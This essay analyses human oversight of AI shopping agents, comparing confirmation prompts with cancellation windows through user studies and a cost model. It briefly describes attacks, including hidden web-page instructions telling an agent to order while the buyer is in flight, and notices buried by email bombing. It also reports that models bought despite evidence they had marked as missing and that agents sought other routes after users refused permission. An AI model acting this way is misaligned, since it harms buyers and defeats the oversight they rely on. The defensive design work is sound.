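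Participants in one group approved or refused every action, and they blocked an average of 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Twelve of the 34 approved the insurance, and 11 approved the lounge pass. In a second group, an automated reviewer let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, who blocked 53.9% of the unrequested ones.

A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For spending, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When prompted, this group approved more of the unrequested actions than the other groups did. Of the 31 people who saw a prompt for the lounge pass, 19 approved it. Overall, the share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that answered every prompt.

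This doesn't fit a simple account of approval fatigue, because people in the third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet were less strict. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although the experiment can't confirm this. The experiment also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Yan counted actions that nobody had requested, but some participants may have wanted them, such as the lounge pass, particularly since the money was imaginary.

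The result gives reason to doubt that a cautious setting on a shopping service leads to cautious decisions. A user who chooses "ask me before spending" may still approve most of what the agent proposes. If she never wants extras such as insurance, a "never" rule protects her better than a confirmation prompt or a cancellation window.

### How often the request is bad

The three studies give very different refusal rates with ordinary prompts.

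| Study | Who answered | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

People did worst in the studies where bad requests were rarest. The studies also differed in their tasks, their participants and how obvious the problem was, so rarity may not be the cause. It could still matter, because people who have just caught bad requests have a reason to check the next one more carefully.

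If rarity does matter, a flag's precision affects how carefully the buyer answers as well as how often the agent interrupts her. A flag that is right half the time might get the attention that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers gave, while one that is right one time in a hundred might get something nearer the 13.6%. The same could apply to cancellation notices, but none of these studies tested that.

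### People who turn the prompts off

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a short command without its effect on the user's files. Some cases fell into both groups. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

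People who approve every prompt don't necessarily trust the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when under time pressure. A shopping service that relaxed its checks after a user's fiftieth approval might therefore be responding to her impatience.

A time-limited veto would be an alternative for such users, but products rarely seem to offer one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of agent permission systems, reports that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated prompts, an automated reviewer that users can adjust little or not at all.

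### From approving to interrupting

Some evidence suggests that experienced users move towards management by exception on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so more than 40% of the time. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's stop.

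Anthropic interprets this as users shifting, with experience, from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in. The Decoder was more skeptical, writing in its report on the study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate nearly doubles, but even experienced users intervene in only about 9% of turns.

The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users are more vigilant either. A user who has turned off prompts can't refuse an action there, so some of her refusals will be recorded as interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Few of these resemble a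 user stopping a bad purchase at the last minute.

Programmers are also often at the screen, and half of the agent's turns end within about 45 seconds. Software is unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it, while a shopper can't test a pump until it arrives.

Claude Code also stops itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Letting shopping agents decide when to ask would be a good way to limit prompts if they were equally ready to do so, but many apparently aren't. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 language models on simulated clothing and hotel purchases. The models almost never asked for clarification, even when an unrated seller offered an unexplained discount. In 60% of the cases where they bought something despite weak product information, they had themselves marked that information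 as missing or conflicting. An agent may therefore recognise a gap in the evidence and buy anyway, which is a reason to have separate software decide when to alert the user.

### What shoppers say they would allow

Shimizu and colleagues also asked 15 people how far an agent should go in 270 purchases. Each person imagined being the shopper described and chose whether the agent should not buy, confirm first or buy automatically. In the most favourable cases, the item matched the shopper's taste, the product information was complete, the price was normal and the shopper could return the item. For these cases, people chose confirming first in 33 of 63 answers, buying automatically in 26 and not buying in 4.

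The 15 participants were more willing to delegate some purchases than others, accepting automatic buying in 50% of hotel answers but only 25% of clothing answers. They also disagreed widely, so a single rule would annoy some users and worry others. Two participants had co-written the paper, but excluding them didn't change these patterns.

The participants couldn't choose "buy unless I cancel by nine tomorrow morning". Some who wanted confirmation might have preferred that to answering a prompt, and some who accepted automatic purchase might have liked a day to change their minds. Their answers show that people are reluctant to let an agent buy without asking, but not how they would rank a cancellation window against a confirmation prompt.

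Shoppers may also prefer to be involved earlier. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it once at the end. Intermediate checks also took less time overall, mainly because people caught early errors before the agent built on them. For the washing-machine pump, the agent could ask about the model number at the start, when a wrong answer would waste a few minutes of searching. A window that opens after the agent has chosen a shop, a model and a delivery date is too late to prevent that wasted work, though the shopper can still cancel the $180 purchase.

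### From operators to shoppers

The drone operators and pilots were on duty, expecting decisions, with their instruments in front of them, so they at least had the chance to look before staying silent. An agent can infer much less from a shopper's silence, because her phone may be in another room. The finding that people miss problems in what they approve probably applies to shoppers too, since it appears among trained pilots, paid testers and ordinary volunteers. The advantage of consent over exception in the drone experiment is weaker evidence about shoppers, because it depended on operators being there to answer.

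Fatigue may be a smaller problem in shopping than in programming. Anthropic's testers could see 50 prompts in one session, while someone whose agent makes three flagged purchases a week would take about four months to see 50. She would also have time to forget the routine between prompts. However, other notifications on her phone could still tire her, and a shopping notice looks much like them.

Shoppers have a large advantage over the operators, who had seconds or minutes to respond. A shopper can have hours to check a shop, measure a cupboard or ask her sister. That time may not be enough, though, since few people use their legal right to cancel a purchase.

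A cancellation window also helps only if the buyer sees the notice in time. Suppose a buyer answers every prompt but catches only 14% of the bad orders, about the rate among Anthropic's testers. If she sees half of her cancellation notices in time, she must catch 28% of the bad orders among those to do equally well. If she leaves some prompts unanswered, she must catch an even larger share, because an order doesn't go through when its prompt is unanswered. The window might still stop more bad orders if having a whole evening makes her much more careful, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

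No published study appears to have randomly assigned agent purchases to a blocking prompt or a cancellation window. The randomised trial described in the discussion of cancellation rates would be more informative if it used Anthropic's method. The researchers could occasionally insert a notice for an item the buyer never requested, such as a second kettle, and stop the order themselves if she didn't. They would then know how many unwanted orders each group had faced, and wouldn't have to guess whether a buyer who stayed silent wanted the item. The trial should also run for months in people's homes, because buyers may miss notices while they are asleep, which would rarely happen in a 20-minute session.

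## When a window costs the buyer less than a prompt

Until someone runs such a trial, a simple cost model can show which facts would determine the choice between a cancellation window and a confirmation prompt. The model takes its terms from the windows and holds in the table.

| Case | Trigger | Length | If nobody responds | Watcher | What cancelling does | Who bears the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
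| Amazon Auto Buy | Price reaches the customer's target | 24 hours | The order stands | Customer | Undoes an order already placed | Amazon |
| US book clubs | Each new selection | At least 10 days | The club ships and bills | Member | Stops the shipment | The club |
| US remittances | Every transfer | 30 minutes | The transfer stands | Sender | Returns the money, unless the recipient has it | The recipient, if the provider waits to send |
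| Indian recurring payments | A charge of up to ₹15,000 | At least 24 hours | The bank pays | Customer | Stops the charge | Almost nobody, since the date is known |
| Singapore bank holds | More than half of a large balance leaves in a day | 24 hours | The bank pays | Customer | Keeps the money in the account | Mostly the customer |
| UK payment delays | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to three extra business days | The bank decides | Bank staff | Keeps the money in the account | The bank, for interest and charges |
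| India's April 2026 proposal | A transfer of ₹10,000 or more to a person | One hour | The bank pays | Payer | Keeps the money in the account | Payer and recipient |
| Bitcoin vaults | Every withdrawal | Set by the owner | The coins leave | Usually a program | Moves the coins to a recovery address | The owner |
| Ethereum time-locks | Every scheduled operation | Set by the contract | Anyone with permission can execute it | Chosen cancellers | Removes the operation from the queue | Whoever needs the operation |

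In most of these cases, the person has already decided something before the delay begins, such as setting a target price or ordering a transfer. Book clubs are the exception, and an agent that chooses the product itself is more like a book club than a bank transfer.

The cases differ most in how much a cancellation can still recover. A vault's owner who cancels gets back everything except fees, while a remittance sender may be too late to cancel after five minutes. The cases also differ in who bears the cost of a long wait. Amazon bears the price risk on its own orders, so it has more reason to keep the window short than a bank that passes most of the cost on to its customers.

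### A cost for each design

The model estimates the buyer's average cost per flagged purchase and excludes the shop's costs. *When Should Users Check?* used a similar model, based on the user's time, to decide when an agent should ask for confirmation.

The values below are illustrations, and nobody has measured them for agent purchases.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Flag precision, the share of flagged purchases the buyer doesn't want | Varies |
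| L | Loss from an unwanted purchase that she can't recover | $200 |
| V | Value of a wanted purchase, which she loses if it lapses | $20 |
| a | Chance that she answers a prompt in time | 0.7 |
| q | Chance that her answer rejects a bad purchase | 0.5 |
| k | Cost of the interruption | $0.50 |
| F | Chance that she sees a cancellation notice in time | 0.8 |
| w | Chance that she cancels a bad purchase she has seen | 0.6 |
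| d | Cost of delaying a wanted purchase | $1 |
| m | Cost of the notice | $0.10 |

prompt cost = p·a·(1−q)·L + (1−p)·(1−a)·V + k

window cost = p·(1−F·w)·L + (1−p)·d + m

With a prompt, the buyer loses $200 if she approves a purchase she doesn't want, and $20 if she doesn't answer in time to get one she does want. With a window, she loses $200 on an unwanted purchase unless she sees the notice and cancels. A wanted purchase goes through, and the only drawback is the delay.

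| Average cost | Unwanted purchase | Wanted purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $70.50 | $6.50 |
| Window | $104.10 | $1.10 |

The prompt saves her $33.60 on each unwanted purchase, and the window saves her $5.40 on each wanted one. The window is cheaper overall if the flag stops more than about six wanted purchases for every unwanted one, which means that less than about 14% of flagged purchases are unwanted. When 5% are unwanted, the average flagged purchase costs her $9.70 with a prompt and $6.25 with a window. At 30%, it costs $25.70 with a prompt and $32 with a window.

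With these assumed values, the prompt stops more unwanted purchases than the window, even though the buyer judges purchases slightly better during the window. Out of 100 unwanted purchases, the prompt stops 65, because she rejects 35 and another 30 lapse when she doesn't answer. With the window, she cancels 48.

### Which assumptions matter

Changing one or two of the values can move the break-even a long way.

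| Change | The window is cheaper until this share of flagged purchases is unwanted |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Interruption costs $2 (k) | 18% |
| She is no better at cancelling than at rejecting (w = q = 0.5) | 10% |
| She catches 13.6% of bad purchases either way (w = q = 0.136) | 9% |
| She catches 13.6% at a prompt but 60% during a window | Always cheaper |
| A lapsed purchase costs her only $3 (V) | 1% |
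| An unwanted purchase costs her only $15 (L) | 72% |

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If people are that careless with prompts but much more careful when they have an evening to think, the window is better no matter how often the flag is right. If they are equally careless with both, the prompt is better for any flag that is right more than 9% of the time. The experiments on approval and veto don't show which case is closer to the truth.

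The value of a missed purchase, V, matters even more. V is what the buyer loses if the order lapses overnight, not the price of the pump. If ten shops stock the pump, she can approve it at breakfast and lose almost nothing, so the prompt is nearly always the better choice. The window helps most when the pump is the last one in stock or a discount ends at midnight.

The cost of interruptions matters less. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which a notification disrupted people's concentration for about seven seconds. At $30 an hour, those seconds are worth about 6 cents, so 10 cents for a notice is reasonable. The 50 cents for a prompt would pay for a minute of the buyer's time, which is longer than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically needed.

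Those volunteers also refused about 8% of legitimate requests when they saw only a short description. The model leaves out these mistakes. Counting them against the prompt would raise the break-even from 14% to about 16%, but buyers may also cancel wanted purchases by mistake during a window.

### Why a more precise flag favours the prompt

A window is riskier to rely on when the flag is more precise. A larger share of the purchases in the window are then unwanted, and the unwanted ones still go through if the buyer misses the notice.

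Suppose a flag is right once in 100 times. A prompt saves the buyer $33.60 on the one bad purchase but costs her $5.40 more than a window on each of the 99 good ones, or about $535 in total. If the flag is right once in three times, the prompt still saves her $33.60 on the bad purchase but costs her only $10.80 more on the two good ones. If people also pay more attention to flags that are often right, q rises with precision, which favours the prompt further unless w rises just as much.

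*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses a similar calculation for a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a person. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If asking has a cost of 3 units, the robot should ask when its diagnosis is right 40% of the time (an expected cost of 5.4, against 7.0 for acting) and act when it is right 80% of the time (3.0, against 4.8 for asking). If asking has a cost of 10 units, the robot should never ask. The equations treat that cost as fixed, but asking a shopper is far worse if she is asleep and the last pump sells out.

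Because precision matters so much, software should choose between the window and the prompt separately for each type of flag. Suppose 90 flagged orders come from shops the buyer has never used, and 5% of them are unwanted. Another 10 are at twice the usual price, and 40% of those are unwanted. Using the window for all 100 orders costs her about $986, and using the prompt for all of them costs $1,194. Using the window for the new shops and the prompt for the high prices costs $884.

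### Purchases timed for inattention

An attacker can choose the moment when the user is least likely to see the notice. A fake shop could advertise a sale that runs from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m., so that any agent watching the price buys while its user is asleep. During the day, an attacker could bury the notice by flooding the user's inbox, which is known as email bombing.

If F falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the window stops 6 out of 100 unwanted purchases instead of 48, and the break-even drops from 14% to about 4%. That calculation assumes the buyer still answers 70% of prompts. At 3 a.m. she would miss most prompts too, but she spends nothing when she misses a prompt. If she answers only 10% of the prompts for purchases the attacker timed, and still answers 70% of the others, the break-even is about 3%.

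A buyer can miss a notice while awake. *AttenTrack* (2025) analysed 9,002 responses to phone notifications and found that people who hadn't noticed one were, on average, concentrating harder. An attacker can't usually tell when a buyer is concentrating, but the buyer's agent may be able to read her calendar. The attacker could hide instructions on a web page for the agent to wait until her flight takes off before ordering.

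Prompts are vulnerable to a different attack, in which the buyer is awake but gets too many requests to answer. With the other values unchanged, the window costs the buyer less at any level of precision if q falls to 0.05, which is about the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session. Limiting an agent's daily prompts would make this attack harder.

### The best length for a window

A longer window gives the buyer more time to see the notice but makes her wait longer for the things she wants. To find the best length, suppose that in each hour she has the same chance of seeing a notice she hasn't already seen. The chance that she has seen it after T hours is then

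F(T) = 1 − exp(−rT)

where r is the hourly rate at which she sees notices. If waiting costs c an hour, the delay d costs c·T, and the cost of the window becomes

p·L·(1 − w·(1 − exp(−rT))) + (1−p)·c·T + m

Making the window slightly longer adds waiting costs at a rate of (1−p)·c an hour. It also prevents losses at a rate of p·L·w·r·exp(−rT), which shrinks as T grows because she has probably seen the notice already. The best length is the point at which the two rates are equal:

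T = (1/r)·ln(p·L·w·r / ((1−p)·c))

Suppose 5% of flagged purchases are unwanted, r is 0.5 an hour and waiting costs 10 cents an hour. With L at $200 and w at 0.6 as before, the fraction inside the logarithm is 3 divided by 0.095, or about 31.6. Its logarithm is 3.45, and dividing that by r gives a window of about 7 hours.

| Length | Chance that she sees the notice | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 63% | $6.50 |
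| 7 hours | 97% | $4.95 |
| 12 hours | 99.8% | $5.25 |
| 24 hours | Almost 100% | $6.38 |

A few extra hours add little cost, but a full-day window costs nearly as much as a two-hour one. Most of the $4.95 at seven hours comes from purchases that the buyer sees and fails to cancel, which a longer window can't fix unless the extra time makes her more careful. For the same reason, raising the loss L from $200 to $2,000 increases the best window length only from about 7 hours to 11.5.

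For some purchases, the formula gives a negative number, which means no window is worth the wait. If a concert starts in two hours and each hour of delay costs the buyer $10 because fewer seats are left, the agent should either buy at once or ask for confirmation.

### How quickly people see notices

Studies of phone notifications show that people see most notices much sooner than this curve predicts, but see some far later.

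*An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (Pielot, Church and de Oliveira, 2014) logged 15 people's phones for a week. The median time to view a notification ranged from 3.5 minutes for messaging apps to 27.7 minutes for email, both at weekends. Silencing the phone didn't make people slower, perhaps because they kept checking it anyway.

*Investigating the Effects of Mood & Usage Behaviour on Notification Response Time* (Heinisch, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured how long 18 people took to open the app behind each of 40,290 notifications. The last column below shows the curve with r at 0.5, the value used above.

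| Time since the notification | Share opened in the study | Share predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 54.3% | 4.1% |
| 1 hour | 75.9% | 39.3% |
| 24 hours | 93.9% | Over 99.9% |

No single value of r fits these results because the average rate fell from about 9.4 per hour in the first five minutes to 0.7 for the rest of the first hour and 0.06 for the remaining 23 hours. People respond at once if they are holding their phone, but may otherwise take all day.

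*Call to Action* (Stach, Mulansky and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found the same pattern. It analysed almost 10 million notifications from 922 Android users and measured how long each stayed on the phone before it was cleared. The median was 21 seconds, but the mean was 16.5 minutes and the standard deviation was 67.6 minutes. If the exponential curve were right, the standard deviation would also be 16.5 minutes, and the median would be about 11 minutes.

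The best window is shorter if the formula uses a more realistic curve, in which the share of notices opened rises with the logarithm of time and passes through Heinisch and colleagues' figures for one hour and one day. With the same costs, the best length is then about 3.6 hours instead of 7. But any window between one and seven hours costs at most 20 cents more than the best one, so the exact length hardly matters for an average user.

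The length of the window matters more for people who rarely check their phones. One participant in Heinisch and colleagues' study opened only 32% of notifications within an hour, while another opened 87%. A one-hour window would protect the second person reasonably well but the first poorly. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes fixed delays from delays that software calculates for each situation. A shopping service could base each user's delay on how quickly they opened its earlier notices.

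Response times also vary with the time of day. In *Smartphone-Based Platform for Affect Monitoring through Flexibly Managed Experience Sampling Methods*, people took an average of 37 minutes to respond to a questionnaire sent between 6 and 9 a.m., but 18 minutes between 9 p.m. and midnight. These averages exclude questionnaires that expired unanswered after two hours. Stach and colleagues also recommend sending notifications between 8 and 11 p.m.

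In their data, the median delay between midnight and 5 a.m. was only 11 seconds, the shortest of any part of the day, but the mean was 31 minutes. Many people who receive a notification at 2 a.m. are probably already using their phones, which would explain the short median. An agent can order a pump at that hour while its user is asleep, so the mean is a better guide than the median.

All these studies probably overstate how many buyers would read a cancellation notice. Pielot and colleagues counted every pending notification as viewed once someone opened the phone's list, even if that person looked at only one. Stach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the user or the app had cleared a notification, and they left out notifications that stayed for more than a day. In their data, the median delay for shopping apps was 20 seconds, about the same as for messages, but the mean was 23 minutes,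 more than twice the mean for messages.

People may also respond more slowly as notices accumulate. *Samply Stream API* reports that participants in a study took longer each day to open its surveys. When *Samply* sent one survey each evening and let people answer whenever they liked, the median response took about 52 minutes, and some people answered the next day. People might be similarly slow to respond to a cancellation notice that gives them hours to act.

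Phones can delay notices too. *Design Guidelines for Improving Mobile Sensing Data Collection* reports that iPhone users missed some requests, or answered them late, after the phone had deferred them or put them in a summary. Developers can mark a notification as time-sensitive to make it more visible, and a cancellation notice should qualify.

### Combining windows and prompts

Based on the model, a window seems better for moderate sums that the buyer can mostly recover, and a prompt for large or irreversible payments. If a shop accepts free returns, a mistaken $180 order might cost her $15 in time and trouble, and the window is cheaper as long as fewer than 72% of flagged orders are unwanted. For a $2,000 sofa that she can't return but could buy elsewhere for $50 more, L is $2,000 and V is $50, and the window is cheaper only if fewer than about 4% are unwanted.

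Whether the prompt is better depends on how the unrecoverable loss compares with the value of getting the item, not on size alone. If the sofa were a rare antique worth $200 more to her than its price, the break-even would be about 15%, almost the same as in the original example.

Software for approving agents' actions already uses similar distinctions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that classifies each action by whether it can be undone and how much damage it could do. The gate blocks dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. A shopping service could add a delay-and-cancel window as a fourth outcome. The service should take the return terms from the shop's own records, since an agent that misreads "final sale" as "free returns" would cause the purchase to be handled the wrong way.

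A prompt for the sofa would still need to make the buyer check the order, since people in Yan's study often chose to be asked and then approved things they hadn't requested. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted to know, before approving an action, whether they could undo it, so the prompt could begin with "You can't return this".

#### A clock that starts when she opens the notice

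The cancellation window could also start only when the buyer opens the notice, and the order could lapse if she never opens it. An attacker would then gain nothing by ordering at 3 a.m., when she is probably asleep. Suppose the agent finds the pump at 11:40 p.m. and she has two hours to cancel after opening the notice. If she opens it at 7:05 a.m., the agent buys the pump at 9:05 unless she cancels. If she hasn't opened it after 24 hours, the order lapses.

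If the buyer opens 80% of notices in time and cancels 60% of the unwanted purchases she sees, this design costs her an average of $64.10 per unwanted purchase and $4.90 per wanted one, both less than with the prompt. It costs less than the ordinary window when more than about 9% of flagged purchases are unwanted.

The comparison with the prompt, though, assumes that the buyer is more likely to open a notice than to answer a prompt, and more likely to catch a bad purchase once she has seen the notice than once she has seen a prompt. If both chances were the same as for a prompt, the costs would be almost identical, because opening the notice and doing nothing would amount to approving the purchase. The window is worth building only if people catch more mistakes when they have two hours to reconsider, or if they open notices more readily than they answer prompts.

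The clock must also start only when the buyer opens that particular notice on her own device, not when she pulls down a list of 12 notifications or when an assistant reads her messages.

The agent can keep researching the purchase while it waits for the buyer to respond. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a missing answer or ask a person who may take a while to reply. When asking is little trouble, the best policy is to ask at once and keep searching in the meantime. A shopping agent could likewise send the notice as soon as it has settled on an order, then check how long the shop has existed and add what it finds to the notice. If it discovers that the shop opened last week, it could replace the cancellation window with a confirmation prompt.

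#### A cap on pending purchases

An attacker who finds one weak moment can use it for several orders. If an agent places ten bad orders of $200 in one night and F is 0.1, the buyer loses about $1,880 on average. A $300 cap on the total value of purchases awaiting her review would let only one into the queue, and the other nine would need her approval.

A purchase should count towards the cap until she has opened its notice, even if the agent has already paid. Otherwise a two-hour window would free up the cap every two hours, and the agent could spend $3,600 in a day without her seeing anything.

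*Right to History* (2026) describes an agent-control system that could do much of the bookkeeping. When the system holds an action for a person to review, it reserves the cost from the agent's budget. If the person approves, the system rechecks the agent's permissions, which may have changed during the hold, and avoids charging the budget twice. If the person doesn't answer within a time limit, the system treats the action as rejected.

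A shopping service could also switch from windows to prompts after a buyer cancels two orders in a week, since the cancellations suggest that more of the agent's purchases are unwanted than the service had assumed. Claude Code's automatic mode has a similar rule. It goes back to asking the user for approval after its safety check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The service would also need to know why the buyer cancelled. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that looked for another way to do a task after a user refused permission. A buyer who cancels the pump because she distrusts the shop may be glad if the agent finds it elsewhere. If she cancels because the machine has started working again, a second order would be another mistake. The notice could offer two buttons, "not from this shop" and "I don't need this".
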